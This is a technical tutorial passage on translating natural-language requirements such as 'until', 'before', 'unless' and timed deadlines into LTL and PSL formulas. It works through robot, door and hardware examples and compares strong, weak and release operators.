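Plain F is F with the interval [0, ∞). *Requirement verification in simulation-based automation testing* (2016) uses this to cover two kinds of requirement with one template. With [0, ∞), the response must "eventually become true", and with a finite interval, it must become true within a given number of seconds.

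A finite deadline changes the kind of property. If p is false at every moment from 0 to 2 seconds, `F[0,2] p` is violated at the end of the second second, and nothing later can repair it. `F[0,2] p` is therefore a safety property, and so is

G (button → F[0,2] stopped)

for an emergency button that must stop a robot within 2 seconds. A monitor can raise the alarm 2 seconds after the press, which it could never do for `G (button → F stopped)`. A deadline doesn't settle every case in a finite log, though. If somebody presses the button half a second before the recording stops and the robot is still moving, the engineer still has to choose between the weak and neutral views.

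### "Stop within 2 seconds" at ten readings a second

A tool that accepts only plain LTL can't read `F[0,2]`, so the deadline has to become a number of steps. At ten readings a second, 2 seconds is 20 steps. A bounded F then unrolls into nested X operators by two rules:

- `F[0,0] p` = `p`
- `F[0,n] p` = `p ∨ X F[0,n−1] p`

Applying the second rule 20 times gives

stopped ∨ X (stopped ∨ X (stopped ∨ … ∨ X stopped))

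with 20 X operators, which check 21 readings in all. Somebody who writes out each reading separately, as `stopped ∨ X stopped ∨ X X stopped ∨ …`, needs 210 X operators for the same meaning. A bounded G unrolls in the same way, with ∧ in place of ∨.

The interval could also run from 1 to 20, which leaves out the reading at which the button is pressed. `F[1,20] stopped` is the same as `X F[0,19] stopped`. The two versions disagree if the robot is standing still when somebody presses the button for a single reading, and then sets off and drives for 3 seconds:

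{button, stopped} { } { } … { } {stopped} {stopped} …

`F[0,20] stopped` is true in the first state because the robot is stationary there. `F[1,20] stopped` is false because the robot is moving in each of the next 20 readings, so only the second formula detects this dangerous run.

But both versions have a more serious flaw, since a robot that pauses for one reading and then drives on satisfies them. "Stop" on an emergency button surely means "stop and stay stopped", at least until a reset. Ignoring the reset, the formula is `F[0,20] G stopped`. The choice between 0 and 1 as the lower bound no longer matters, because a robot that stays stopped from step 0 also stays stopped from step 1. The phrase "in the next two steps" raises the same question of whether to count the current state.

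The upper limit also needs checking, because the button press and the stop can happen between readings. The software may detect the press up to a tenth of a second late, and the same is true of the stop. If both last long enough to be detected, `F[0,20]`, counted from the first reading with the button pressed, accepts some stops that took almost 2.1 seconds. `F[0,19]` rejects some stops that took between 1.9 and 2 seconds, but it is better for a hard safety limit because it accepts only stops that took less than 2 seconds.

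Changing the sampling rate changes the meaning of an unrolled formula:

| Readings per second | Steps in 2 seconds | Time allowed by `F[0,20]` |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 10 | 4 seconds |
| 10 | 20 | 2 seconds |
| 50 | 100 | 0.4 seconds |
| 100 | 200 | 0.2 seconds |

If somebody speeds up the readings without updating the formula, the robot will trigger alarms after good stops, and an engineer will probably find the mistake. If somebody slows the readings down to save battery, the formula will allow 4 seconds to stop, and no alarm will reveal the mistake. Some reading intervals also don't divide evenly into the deadline. With one reading every 0.3 seconds, the limit has to be 6 steps (1.8 seconds) or 7 steps (2.1 seconds).

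Păun and Chechik's work shows which formulas are at risk. They call a formula "closed under stuttering" if repeating a state never changes its truth value. Doubling the sampling rate has much the same effect as repeating every state, if nothing changes between the old readings. Every LTL formula without X is closed under stuttering, so `F stopped` is unaffected, but only because it has no deadline. The unrolled `F[0,20] stopped` is not closed under stuttering. Păun and Chechik prove that `F (¬blue ∧ X blue)` is, even though it uses X to refer to neighbouring states. The simplest precaution is to specify the deadline in seconds and have software recalculate the number of steps whenever the sampling rate changes.

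When readings are irregular, splitting a deadline into two steps can also change whether a formula is true. Ho and colleagues distinguish signals, where the system is observed at every instant, from timed words, which are sequences of timestamped snapshots. Suppose a logger saves a snapshot only when something changes, and it saves one at 0 seconds and the next at 2 seconds, when the robot stops. On this timed word, `F[2,2] stopped` is true at time 0. But `F[1,1] F[1,1] stopped`, which splits the two seconds into two one-second steps, is false because there is no snapshot at 1 second from which to evaluate the second step. On a signal, both formulas would be true.

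### "Immediately", "soon" and "for a while"

Requirements often give no numeric deadline, and readers supply one from what they know about the machine. *How Do Practitioners Interpret Conditionals in Requirements?* asked 104 practitioners when the response should happen in each of 12 conditional requirements, with cue words such as "if", "when" and "after". They placed the response at some indefinite later point in 37.1% of the 1,248 answers, at the same time as the condition in 29.8%, immediately afterwards in 20.1%, and in no particular order in 13%. They agreed least on requirements that used "when".

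Four sentences described an automatic car door, and another four had the same grammar but used abstract names such as "event A". Participants chose an indefinite later point in 47.1% of answers for the abstract versions. For the car door, the published figures imply that they did so in only about 18%, while 31.3% of answers were for immediately afterwards. People know that a car door should react at once, and they read that knowledge into the sentence. A translator who doesn't know the machine would be more likely to write F, which omits the deadline. The survey is limited because 94.2% of participants were not native English speakers and most worked in Germany, but many requirements have readers like them.

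"Immediately" can mean the same state, the next state or a short delay. Chen and colleagues pair "instantly observed" with a plain implication in the same state, `G (a → b)`. Another example, which they gave GPT-3 as a guide, pairs "once (prop_4) occurs then immediately (prop_2)" with `prop_4 → prop_2`. Without the G, this formula applies only to the first state, so it is far too weak if `prop_4` might occur later.

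A physical machine often cannot satisfy the same-state reading, and the extra step in `G (alarm → X open)` may not help much. At a thousand samples a second, one step lasts a millisecond, which is too short for a door to open. The formula `G (alarm → F[0,0.5] open)` gives the door half a second to open at any sampling rate.

"Soon" and "promptly" contain even less information, and the number has to come from the situation. Suppose a light barrier stands 3 metres from a robot arm and people approach at up to 1.5 metres per second. Someone crossing the barrier could reach the arm in 2 seconds, so "the arm must stop promptly" has to mean less than 2 seconds, with some margin for the sensor. Recording the distance and walking speed next to the formula is worthwhile because an engineer who later moves the barrier will know that the deadline has to change.

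Templates can at least prevent writers from forgetting the number. Rajhans, Mavrommati and colleagues, in *Specification and Runtime Verification of Temporal Assessments in Simulink*, observe that engineers are often unfamiliar with the symbols of temporal logic, and they present a tool that lets them specify timing without those symbols. One requirement in the documentation from MathWorks is about a vibration that has to die down. If a signal S exceeds a value P in magnitude, then within d seconds it must settle below Q and stay there for u seconds. The four letters show the engineer exactly what is missing. A direct translation is

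G (|S| > P → F[0,d] G[0,u] |S| < Q)

Even this wording is ambiguous. With d = 10 and u = 3, a signal that drops below Q at 9 seconds and rises again at 12.5 satisfies the formula. But "within d seconds" might include the 3 seconds that the signal must stay below Q. The formula would then need `F[0,7] G[0,3]`, which this signal violates.

"For a while" poses the corresponding problem for G, and giving a number doesn't resolve it unless "timestep" is also defined. Chen and colleagues translate "for 354 timesteps" as `G[0,354]`. This is right if a timestep is the interval between two readings, because reading 354 comes 354 intervals after reading 0. If a timestep is a reading, the formula covers one reading too many and should be `G[0,353]`.

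The writer also has to decide whether the condition must end. "Run the fan for 5 minutes after shutdown" may set a minimum, to cool the motor, or an exact time, to save the battery as well. With the interval in minutes, `G (shutdown → G[0,5] fan)` expresses only the minimum, and a fan that runs all night satisfies it. If shutdown marks the moment of switching off, a rule that also saves the battery could be

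G (shutdown → (G[0,5] fan ∧ F[5,6] ¬fan))

The fan then has a minute in which to switch off, since no real fan stops at exactly 5 minutes.

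## "Until": must the end event happen?

A rule with "until" applies until some event happens, but the event may never happen. Suppose a hospital robot with the rule "Do not enter until cleared" is waiting outside the laboratory, and the only supervisor who can clear it has left the hospital for good. On one reading the rule can no longer be satisfied, on another the robot must wait forever, and on a third it may go in.

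### If clearance never comes

Let e mean "the robot is in the laboratory" and c mean "the supervisor is giving clearance". The three readings are:

- Strong: `¬e U c`. Clearance must come, and the robot must stay out until it does.
- Weak: `¬e W c`. The robot must stay out until clearance comes, and forever if it never comes.
- Conditional: `F c → (¬e U c)`. If clearance ever comes, the robot must stay out until then. If it never comes, there is no restriction.

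Four traces show how they differ:

| What happens | Trace | Strong | Weak | Conditional |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The robot waits, gets clearance and enters | { } { } {c} {e} {e} … | true | true | true |
| The robot waits forever | { } { } { } { } … | false | true | true |
| The robot enters, and clearance never comes | { } {e} {e} {e} … | false | false | true |
| The robot enters, and clearance comes too late | { } {e} {e, c} {e} {e} … | false | false | false |

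Each formula implies the ones to its right.

Under the strong reading, every valid plan has to include clearance. If the robot cannot influence the supervisor, synthesis software will report that no controller can guarantee the formula. If the robot can reach a button that gives clearance, a valid plan may consist of pressing it, even if the robot has no work to do in the laboratory that day.

Under the weak reading, the robot may enter after clearance or stay outside forever. It doesn't have to request clearance, or to enter once it is cleared.

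The conditional reading is the dangerous one, because a run without clearance satisfies the formula whatever the robot does. If the planner's model of the hospital contains no supervisor on the night shift, the planner can send the robot straight in. A robot that could prevent clearance, for instance by unplugging the supervisor's terminal, could also satisfy the formula by doing so. A controller that can neither predict nor prevent clearance has to wait, because the supervisor might give clearance just after the robot has gone in. In that setting the conditional formula permits the same behaviour as the weak one, so an engineer who tests it only there won't notice the difference.

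Both formulas are safety properties, but a runtime monitor detects their violations at different times. When the robot enters without clearance, a monitor for the weak formula raises the alarm at once. A monitor for the conditional formula raises it only when the supervisor later gives clearance, because the run still satisfies the formula if clearance never comes.

### One letter apart

The catalogue Specification Patterns lists three ways to write weak until:

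p W q = (p U q) ∨ G p = F ¬p → (p U q) = p U (q ∨ G p)

`(p U q) ∨ G p` is the definition. The version with an arrow follows from two facts: `φ → ψ` means the same as `¬φ ∨ ψ`, and `¬F ¬p` ("p never fails") means the same as `G p`. So:

F ¬p → (p U q)
= ¬F ¬p ∨ (p U q)
= G p ∨ (p U q)
= p W q

Suppose `p U (q ∨ G p)` holds. Then p holds up to some state where either q is true or p holds from then on. In the first case, `p U q` holds. In the second, p holds in the whole trace, so `G p` holds. Conversely, `p U q` implies the formula because `q ∨ G p` is true at the state where q occurs, and `G p` implies it because `q ∨ G p` is true at T₀.

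With `¬e` for p and `c` for q, the arrow version of the weak reading is

F e → (¬e U c)

and the conditional reading is

F c → (¬e U c)

The weak formula means "if the robot ever enters, clearance must come first". The conditional formula means "if clearance ever comes, the robot must not enter before it". The weak formula can be written as `(¬e U c) ∨ G ¬e` and the conditional formula, without its arrow, as `(¬e U c) ∨ G ¬c`, so they differ only in the last letter. A run that violates the strong formula therefore satisfies the weak one only if the robot never enters, and the conditional one only if nobody ever gives clearance.

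An engineer can arrive at the conditional formula by sensible steps. The strong formula requires clearance, which the robot can't guarantee, so the engineer adds the assumption that clearance will come and writes "assumption → guarantee". This has the weakness that Tabuada and Neider's robust version of LTL is meant to reduce, since the system may do anything once the assumption fails. A better repair leaves the prohibition outside the implication and makes only the goal depend on clearance:

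(¬e W c) ∧ (F c → F e)

Under this formula the robot never enters without clearance, and if clearance comes, it does enter at some point.

### "Before", "between" and "after … until" in the pattern catalogue

Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett (1999), in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, explain the thinking behind the catalogue. Engineers who are not experts in temporal logic pick a pattern, such as absence ("P is false") or precedence ("S precedes P"), and a scope, which is the part of the run where the pattern must hold. The five scopes are the whole run, before R, after Q, between Q and R, and after Q until R. According to *Property Specification Scopes*, a companion page, a specification counts as true if the events that delimit its scope never occur. The exception is "after Q until R", which is like "between Q and R" but continues if R never occurs.

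This convention matters for the word "before". "The robot must not enter before clearance" sounds like a paraphrase of "Do not enter until cleared". An engineer who looks it up in the catalogue will probably choose absence with the scope "before R", whose formula is `F c → (¬e U c)`, the conditional reading. An engineer who thinks of the same rule as "clearance precedes entry" will choose precedence and get `¬e W c`. The English wording doesn't show that these requirements differ. To get the strong reading, an engineer must combine precedence with a separate existence pattern, `F c`.

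The version of precedence in the 1999 paper is even easier to confuse with absence before R. With e and c filled in, it is

F e → (¬e U (c ∧ ¬e))

This is the arrow form of weak until, with the added condition that clearance come strictly before entry. It starts with an F and an arrow, like the formula for absence before clearance, and the choice of event after the F matters most.

For absence, the two scopes with both a start and an end have these formulas:

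- Between Q and R: `G ((Q ∧ ¬R ∧ F R) → (¬P U R))`
- After Q until R: `G ((Q ∧ ¬R) → (¬P W R))`

Suppose that a robot arm must not move while a technician is in its cell, and that technicians sign in and out. An engineer might well describe this as "no movement between sign-in and sign-out". But on the trace

{ } {in} {move} { } { } …

the technician signs in, the arm moves, and nobody ever signs out. The "between" formula is true here because its condition `F out` fails. If the arm injures the technician so badly that they never sign out, the accident itself makes the formula true. The "after … until" formula is false as soon as the arm moves.

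The elevator rule that opens Dwyer and colleagues' paper has the same gap. Between a call from a floor and the opening of the doors there, the elevator may arrive at that floor at most twice. The LTL version has five nested untils, and its condition includes `F open`, so an elevator that passes the waiting passenger a hundred times and never opens its doors satisfies the formula. Dwyer and colleagues chose the example to show how hard such formulas are to write, not to discuss this case, and the "between" scope is a fair translation of their English. But a passenger would want "after … until", which forbids the third arrival whether or not the doors ever open.

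It would be wrong to conclude that "between" always goes with U and "after … until" with W. When something has to happen within the scope, the catalogue has them the other way round. Take a robot that must sound its horn between starting to reverse and stopping:

- Between: `G ((reverse ∧ ¬stop) → (¬stop W (horn ∧ ¬stop)))`
- After … until: `G ((reverse ∧ ¬stop) → (¬stop U (horn ∧ ¬stop)))`

Here the until ends with the horn, not with the stop. If the robot reverses forever in silence, the "between" formula is true because it requires the horn only if the robot eventually stops, while the "after … until" formula is false because it requires the horn even if the robot never stops. So "after … until" is the stricter scope for both patterns, even though the operators have swapped.

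Dwyer and colleagues collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources, and 511 matched one of their patterns. Of these, 438 applied to the whole run, 29 had the scope "between", 25 "after", 11 "after … until" and 8 "before". Among absence specifications, 18 used "between" and 9 used "after … until". These counts are weak evidence of what engineers elsewhere would choose, since the authors, their collaborators and their students wrote 304 of the specifications. Within that group, the share with a scope other than the whole run rose from 5% to 33% once the catalogue existed. The authors also found about 10 specifications that were clearly wrong. A "between" where the writer needed "after … until" would rarely look clearly wrong, because the two agree on every run in which the end event happens.

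### "Unless", "before", "only after", "as long as" and "till"

Several other English expressions raise the same question. This table gives a usual formula for each and the most important doubt about it:

| English | Usual formula | Doubtful case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| p unless q | `p W q` | p may have to return when q stops: `G (¬q → p)` |
| p as long as r | `G (r → p)` | A permission reverses the arrow: `G (p → r)` |
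| A before B | `¬B W A` | A may be due even if B never happens: `¬B U A` |
| A only after B | `¬A W B` | B may be a phase that has to finish first |
| p till q | `p W q` or `p U q` | The same as for "until" |

Some textbooks call W the "unless" operator, and "The doors stay shut unless the alarm sounds" matches it in one respect, since neither requires an alarm to occur. But `shut W alarm` places no restriction on the doors after the first alarm. The trace {shut} {alarm} { } { } …, where the doors stay open after the alarm has stopped, satisfies it and violates `G (¬alarm → shut)`. The G formula is stronger because, if it holds, the doors can first be open only in a state with an alarm, which is all that `shut W alarm` requires. W is suitable for a fire door that someone has to reset by hand, while a door that should close again by itself needs the G formula.

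FRET, a NASA tool that accepts requirements in a restricted English, gives "unless" a different meaning from either of these. Mavridou's *Capturing and Analyzing Requirements with FRET* defines "unless X" as equivalent to "upon not X", where "upon" introduces a trigger that fires when X becomes false, or at the start if X is false then. In "Unless alarm the door shall always satisfy shut", the trigger fires immediately if there is no alarm at the start. Since "always" after a trigger means from then on, the door has to stay shut for the rest of the run, even if a fire later sets off the alarm. The safer wording is "The door shall always satisfy if !alarm then shut", which puts the condition inside the "always" and corresponds to `G (¬alarm → shut)`.

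"As long as" has two opposite uses. "The fan must run as long as the engine is hot" is a duty, and its formula is `G (hot → fan)`. "The robot may move as long as the light is green" is a permission, and its formula is `G (move → green)`. `G (green → move)` would be wrong because the robot may stand still at a green light. A duty can also apply to a single stretch of time. If the engine is hot now and an operator says "Keep the fan on as long as the engine is hot", the formula is `fan W ¬hot`, which does not apply if the engine heats up again later. Strong until would require the engine to cool down, which the fan may not be able to achieve.

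"Before" leaves open whether either event has to happen. One of Mavridou's examples is "The system shall, before TakeOff, satisfy CheckListTasksCompleted". If the flight is cancelled, most people would say that the crew no longer has to finish the checklist, so the formula is `¬takeoff W checklist`. An order to the crew to "complete the checklist before take-off" sounds more like `¬takeoff U checklist`, because the crew has to complete the checklist. PSL, the industrial specification language, lets the writer choose between a weak and a strong form of the operator, and the training company Doulos lists `before!` as the strong one.

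*Limitations of a modal analysis of before and after* notes that when a statement of fact is true, its "after" clause must also be true, but its "before" clause need not be. "The battery died before the robot reached its dock" can be true even if the robot never reached its dock. The sentence does assert that the battery died, so it corresponds to `¬dock U died`. A requirement doesn't assert that anything has happened, so this evidence can't show which of the two formulas for the checklist is right.

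A "before" sentence can also describe a condition that must last up to an event. Mavridou gives the example of an indicator that must be off before the system enters its energized mode. The natural formula is `off W energized`. The catalogue's scope "before R" would give `F energized → (off U energized)`, which holds even if the indicator is always on, provided the system is never energized.

"Only after" is the least ambiguous of these expressions because "only" marks the sentence as a restriction. In Mavridou's example, the system may satisfy "fired" only after arming mode, so `¬fired W arming` is a reasonable first draft, and without arming there must be no firing at all. The remaining doubt is whether "after arming mode" means after it has begun or after it has ended. If arming has to finish first, the formula is

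¬fired W (arming ∧ ¬fired ∧ X ¬arming)

Leaving out "only" changes the requirement. "Fire after arming" is a command, `G (arming → F fired)`, which requires a shot once arming happens but doesn't forbid an earlier one.

### When the choice makes no difference

Robots often get a goal and an ordering rule in one command, such as "Go to the ward, but not until you have been to the pharmacy". With A for the ward and B for the pharmacy, strong and weak until then give the same result:

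F A ∧ (¬A U B) = F A ∧ (¬A W B)

The left side implies the right side because `¬A U B` implies `¬A W B`. For the other direction, suppose `F A` and `¬A W B` both hold. By the definition of W, either `¬A U B` or `G ¬A` holds. `G ¬A` contradicts `F A`, so `¬A U B` holds. For the robot, weak until allows it to skip the pharmacy only if it never goes to the ward, but the command requires it to go there.

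The conditional formula still differs here, because a robot that drives straight to the ward and never visits the pharmacy satisfies `F A ∧ (F B → (¬A U B))`.

More generally, `p U q` and `p W q` agree whenever the rest of the specification guarantees that q will happen or that p will fail at some point. They agree for "Stay in the dock till 6 p.m." because 6 p.m. always comes, but they can differ on a log that stops at 5 p.m. If q is certain to happen, the conditional formula agrees with them as well.

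The strong and weak versions agree only while the goal stays in the specification. If the hospital stores the goal and the ordering rule as separate requirements and then cancels the trip to the ward, `¬A U B` still requires the robot to visit the pharmacy, while `¬A W B` lets it stay where it is. With the weak version, some contradictions also do not show up until there is a goal. Suppose one rule forbids visiting the ward before the pharmacy and another forbids visiting the pharmacy before the ward. The robot can satisfy both by visiting neither, but not once it is ordered to go to one of them.

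### Does English "until" promise the end event?

*Liminal Until* (Condoravdi and Francez, 2018) builds on a distinction between two uses of "until". The use linguists call durative specifies how long something lasted, as in "They played until the bar closed down", while the punctual use specifies when something finally happened, as in "Mary didn't get home until noon".

With durative "until", a listener tends to assume that the activity then stopped, but the speaker can cancel this inference. For example, a speaker can say that a lake was warm until early September and then add that it stayed warm until December. With "not … until", the listener concludes that the main-clause event did happen, and the speaker can't cancel that inference. It sounds contradictory to say that the lake didn't get warm until August and didn't get warm then either.

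Karttunen (1974) proposed that the punctual use carries a background assumption that Mary got home at or before noon. The negated sentence denies that she got home before noon, so she must have got home at noon. In Condoravdi and Francez's weaker version, the sentence commits the speaker only to her getting home at noon or later, and the listener infers "not later" from the speaker's choice of noon. Some linguists reject the idea that English has two different words "until" and derive both uses from the durative one, but they have difficulty explaining why the implication that Mary got home can't be cancelled.

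"The robot did not enter until the supervisor cleared it" is a sentence of the punctual kind, and it implies that the robot entered. A formula that includes this implication is

(¬e U c) ∧ F e

The best-documented inference from "not … until" concerns the entry. Once the formula includes that inference, weak until (W) can replace strong until (U) without changing the meaning, by the equivalence in the previous section.

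There is less evidence about whether the end event must happen. In Condoravdi and Francez's analysis, the phrase after "until" refers to a time and so presupposes that the time exists, which fits strong until. But the analysis covers statements, mostly about the past, where the speaker already knows what happened. A rule about the future also has to cover runs in which the end event never happens. If passengers must stay seated until the seat-belt sign goes off, and the sign gets stuck on, passengers who stay seated haven't broken the rule. This suggests weak until, although it is a judgement about one example, not an experimental result.

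Replacing "until" with "before" can change what a requirement implies. Condoravdi and Francez observe that one can say few people managed to leave before Hungary closed its border, and no one afterwards. With "until", the words "and no one afterwards" sound wrong, because "until" implies that something changed at that point. An editor who changes "not until clearance" to "not before clearance" therefore loses the implication that the robot is supposed to go in afterwards. Neither `¬e U c` nor `¬e W c` expresses this implication, so if the writer meant it, the formula also needs `F c → F e`.

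Formal languages don't agree on a default either. In standard LTL, U is strong. In the *Property Specification Language Reference Manual* for PSL, plain `until` is weak, so `busy until done` allows busy to stay true forever. The strong form is `busy until! done`. *A Practical Introduction to PSL* gives the general rule that an operator without an exclamation mark is weak. In Forge, a modelling language, `stopped until green_light` also requires the light to turn green at some point. The course notes *Obligations and The Past* justify this by consistency with industrial languages, but PSL is an industrial language and its plain `until` is weak. Copying `stopped until green_light` from Forge into PSL gives a valid property that no longer requires the light to turn green.

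The PSL manual also calls any property with a non-negated strong operator a liveness property. This is a simplification, because strong until also has a safety part.

### Choosing a default

When nobody can ask the writer, weak until is usually the better choice for a prohibition. `¬e U c` equals `(¬e W c) ∧ F c`, so both formulas forbid exactly the same early entries. The strong formula adds only that clearance must come, which doesn't keep the robot out of the laboratory any longer. The stricter formula was the safer first draft for "always" because it covered more dangerous states, but that reasoning doesn't apply to "until", where the stricter formula adds a requirement on the supervisor.

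The extra demand can even do harm, because it may lead a planner to press the clearance button or may leave the synthesis software without a solution. An engineer who tries to fix the specification by assuming that clearance will come may end up with the conditional formula, which is worse than either of the others. Weak until also suits a runtime monitor because it is a safety property.

There is still a case for strong until as a general default, because a model checker will report any run in which the end event never happens, and the engineer can then decide whether that run is acceptable. Under weak until, the same run passes unreported. This argument is strongest for a duty that has to end. For example, a cleaning robot might have to keep a corridor closed until the floor is clean. `closed W clean` allows the robot to close the corridor and never clean it, while `closed U clean` requires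 it to finish the cleaning that the corridor was closed for. Similarly, "Keep the brakes on until the train has stopped" needs strong until if the requirement is meant to cover stopping as well as braking.

The more useful test is probably whether the system controls the end event. For "Sound the alarm until somebody acknowledges it", weak until fits because the alarm can't make anybody acknowledge it. The floor and train examples need strong until because the system itself has to bring about the end event. Like F, strong until sets no deadline, but a time interval can add one. With time in minutes, `closed U[0,30] clean` requires the robot to finish within half an hour.

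A short test run is a poor reason to choose weak until. Eisner and Fisman discuss a hardware rule under which a request signal must stay on until the request is granted, and every request must receive a grant:

G (request → X (request U grant))

If a simulation can stop between a request and its grant, this formula may report a failure even though the design is correct. An engineer could avoid the false alarm by writing W instead of U, but the formula would then also accept a design that never grants anything. Eisner and Fisman argue that the formula should describe the design and stay the same for every verification method. The engineer can keep the U and have the simulator evaluate unfinished runs in the weak view, which doesn't count a pending grant as a failure.

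## "Until": when the condition stops, and what happens the next time

Even if the end event is certain to happen, "until" leaves open what the rule requires of p afterwards. In LTL, `p U q` and `p W q` restrict p only in the states before q. Once q holds, p may stop, continue, or stop and start again, although readers often assume that it stops.

### Does the condition have to end?

Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, in *Eventually, Understanding Operationalizing Misconceptions in LTL*, put two sentences side by side: "The robot won't leave the dock until its battery is full" and "The robot's motor is always on until it reaches the destination". A robot that stays in the dock with a full battery doesn't seem to break the first rule. The second sentence suggests that the motor goes off on arrival, and `on U dest` doesn't require that. The formula that forces the stop is `on U (¬on ∧ dest)`,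 or in general

p U (¬p ∧ q)

Some people believe that plain U already has this meaning. The researchers call this the "Exclusive U" misconception, and their online tutor corrects it by explaining that x doesn't have to stop being true when y becomes true.

The formula with the forced stop is still looser than it looks, because it doesn't say on which visit to the destination the motor must stop. A stricter version also forbids any earlier visit:

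| What the robot does | Trace | `on U dest` | `on U (¬on ∧ dest)` | `(on ∧ ¬dest) U (¬on ∧ dest)` |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stops on arrival | {on} {on} {dest} {dest} … | true | true | true |
| Arrives but never switches off | {on} {on} {on, dest} {on, dest} … | true | false | false |
| Drives past, comes back and stops | {on} {on, dest} {on} {dest} {dest} … | true | true | false |
| Stops on arrival, then sets off again | {on} {dest} {on} {on} … | true | true | true |

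The second trace satisfies `p U q` but not `p U (¬p ∧ q)`. To exclude the last trace as well, the engineer has to replace `¬on ∧ dest` in the strictest formula with `dest ∧ G ¬on`, which requires the motor to stay off from then on.

Changing U to W can remove the requirement that the motor stop. `on W (¬on ∧ dest)` holds on the second trace because the motor is on forever. `(on ∧ ¬dest) W (¬on ∧ dest)` keeps the requirement. It allows the robot to travel forever without arriving, but if the robot arrives, the motor must go off.

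A condition that refers to later states can also outlast its end event. Suppose that until a reset, every request must get an answer three steps later:

(request → X X X answer) W reset

The formula is false on { } {request} {reset} { } { } …, because the request in T₁ still needs an answer in T₄ even though the reset comes before then. Eisner and Fisman use a similar trace to explain why hardware engineers wanted a separate reset operator, which cancels whatever is still outstanding. PSL's version is `abort`, and the *Property Specification Language Reference Manual* illustrates it with a request that no longer needs an acknowledgement once cancelled.

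### What "not … until" adds

"The robot must wait outside until cleared" and "The robot must not enter until cleared" both become `¬e W c`. In English, only the second implies that the robot then goes in, an effect of "not … until" described by Condoravdi and Francez.

Removing the "not" is a quick way to distinguish the durative and punctual uses of "until". In *Punctual Until as a Scalar NPI*, Condoravdi contrasts "He didn't arrive until yesterday" with the ungrammatical "He arrived until yesterday". "The robot entered until clearance" is just as odd, while "The robot waited until clearance" is fine. Adding "only" is another test. Condoravdi and Francez accept "She stayed only until noon" but not "She didn't arrive only until noon". Writers can also use "only until" to show that a condition ends, since "Run the fan only until noon" clearly means that the reader should switch it off at noon.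 A translator can use these tests even if English has only one "until", as *The Complex Beauty of Boundary Adverbials* argues.

"Do not start until told" probably does not order a start by itself. If the background assumption of "not … until" statements carries over to instructions, the writer assumes that a start is planned rather than ordering one, and sets only the earliest moment for it. A robot that nobody ever tells to start obeys the rule by standing still.

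Once somebody does tell it, the verb matters. "Told" most naturally means "told to start", so the later command creates the duty. "Cleared" means only that the robot now has permission. The formulas are:

- Do not start until told: `(¬start W told) ∧ G (told → F start)`
- Do not enter until cleared: `¬e W c`

If the robot ignores the command, the trace {told} { } { } … satisfies `¬start W told` but not the whole first formula. F sets no deadline, so the duty to start is better written as a separate requirement with a time limit.

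With verbs for continuing activities, the "not" can also apply to the whole until-phrase. "The pump must not run until the tank is empty" may mean that the pump has to stay off as long as there is liquid in the tank. It may also mean that the pump must not keep running all the way to empty, presumably because running dry would damage it. Condoravdi and Francez call these the "throughout-not" and "not-throughout" readings, and Staniszewski (2020) describes the first as "until" taking scope over the negation. In LTL they are:

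- Throughout-not: `¬run W empty`
- Not-throughout: `G (run → ¬(run U empty))`

The trace {run} {run} { } { } …, where the pump stops in good time, satisfies only the second. The trace { } {empty} {run, empty} { } …, where the pump starts in an empty tank, satisfies only the first. The first is therefore the wrong choice for a pump that must not run dry, because it forbids pumping until the tank is empty, which is the situation the rule was supposed to prevent.

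### The state in which the end event happens

A robot cell might have two safeguards, a gate lock and a light curtain, which is a row of beams that stops the machine when somebody breaks one. The rule is "Keep the gate locked until the light curtain is on". The formula `locked W curtain` allows the gate to be unlocked in the first state where the curtain is on. If the software takes readings at intervals, the gate could have opened slightly before the curtain came on, and the readings would not show the gap.

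An overlapping until requires the lock to hold in that state too. One can write it as `locked W (locked ∧ curtain)` or, with the release operator, as `curtain R locked`. Strong release, written M, also requires the end event to happen. PSL and SVA have a separate keyword for each combination:

| | q may never happen | q must happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| p may already be false when q first holds | `p W q`; PSL `until`; SVA `until` | `p U q`; PSL `until!`; SVA `s_until` |
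| p must still be true when q first holds | `q R p`; PSL `until_`; SVA `until_with` | `q M p`; PSL `until!_`; SVA `s_until_with` |

The order of the two parts is easy to get wrong. In R and M the end event normally comes first, as in the translation rules in *LTL Translation Improvements in Spot 1.0* (Duret-Lutz, 2014), a paper about a model-checking library. But *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (2024), which maps a language for goals onto LTL, defines M with the lasting condition first. Under that definition, `curtain M locked` would require the curtain to stay on until the gate is locked.

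An overlap alone doesn't make the handover safe, because the curtain could fail afterwards. A separate formula has to require at least one safeguard in every state:

| Trace | `locked W curtain` | `curtain R locked` | `G (locked ∨ curtain)` |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| {locked} {locked} {curtain} {curtain} … | true | false | true |
| {locked} {locked, curtain} {curtain} {curtain} … | true | true | true |
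| {locked} {locked, curtain} { } { } … | true | true | false |

The first trace has no overlap, and the third loses both safeguards after the overlap. Only the second is a good handover, and singling it out requires both `curtain R locked` and `G (locked ∨ curtain)`.

The boundary state also matters for "before". PSL's plain `before` requires the first event to be strictly earlier, while plain `until` allows the condition to stop holding in the state where the end event occurs. If clearance and entry coincide in T₀, "not enter until clear" is therefore true in PSL, but "clear before enter" is false. The variant `before_` allows both events to occur in the same state.

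Chip designers meet the same issue when one component holds a request signal on until another acknowledges it. In the forum thread *Until_with evaluation*, an engineer writes the rule as `req |-> req s_until_with ack`, so that the request stays on through the acknowledgement. If the request must also go off in the next state, an LTL formula for one such exchange is

(req ∧ ¬ack) U (req ∧ ack ∧ X ¬req)

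Without the X operator, the request would have to be on and off at the same time. In *SVA*, another forum thread, Cohen describes how an attempt to combine the two demands leads to this contradiction.

### When the end event is already true

If q holds in T₀, `p U q` and `p W q` are true whether or not p holds. In an example trace in the PSL manual, `a until! b` holds at times 7 and 8 because b is true, even though a is false at both. The overlapping forms are stricter because they also require p to hold in the state where q holds.

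This is usually what people want. Nobody needs to wait for a cell that is already clear. But if the factory robot's sensor reports "clear" for one state while it powers up, the trace is

{clear} { } { } { } …

and `locked W clear` is true on it, although the arm is unlocked with a worker in the cell from T₁ onwards. So is `locked U clear`.

Some logics use a strict until, under which the end event must occur in a later state. *Automata and temporal logic over arbitrary linear time* (2011) adopts this definition and notes that on ordinary infinite traces the choice doesn't affect what the logic can express. But copying a formula between tools that use different definitions can change its meaning. The strict version of `locked U clear` corresponds to `X (locked U clear)` in the usual notation, which is false on the trace above. It would be true if the sensor's false reading lasted two states,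 so the more thorough repair is to make the rule apply again whenever the cell is occupied.

### Putting G in front of an until

The obvious way to make a rule apply again is to put a G in front. The result has a surprisingly simple equivalent:

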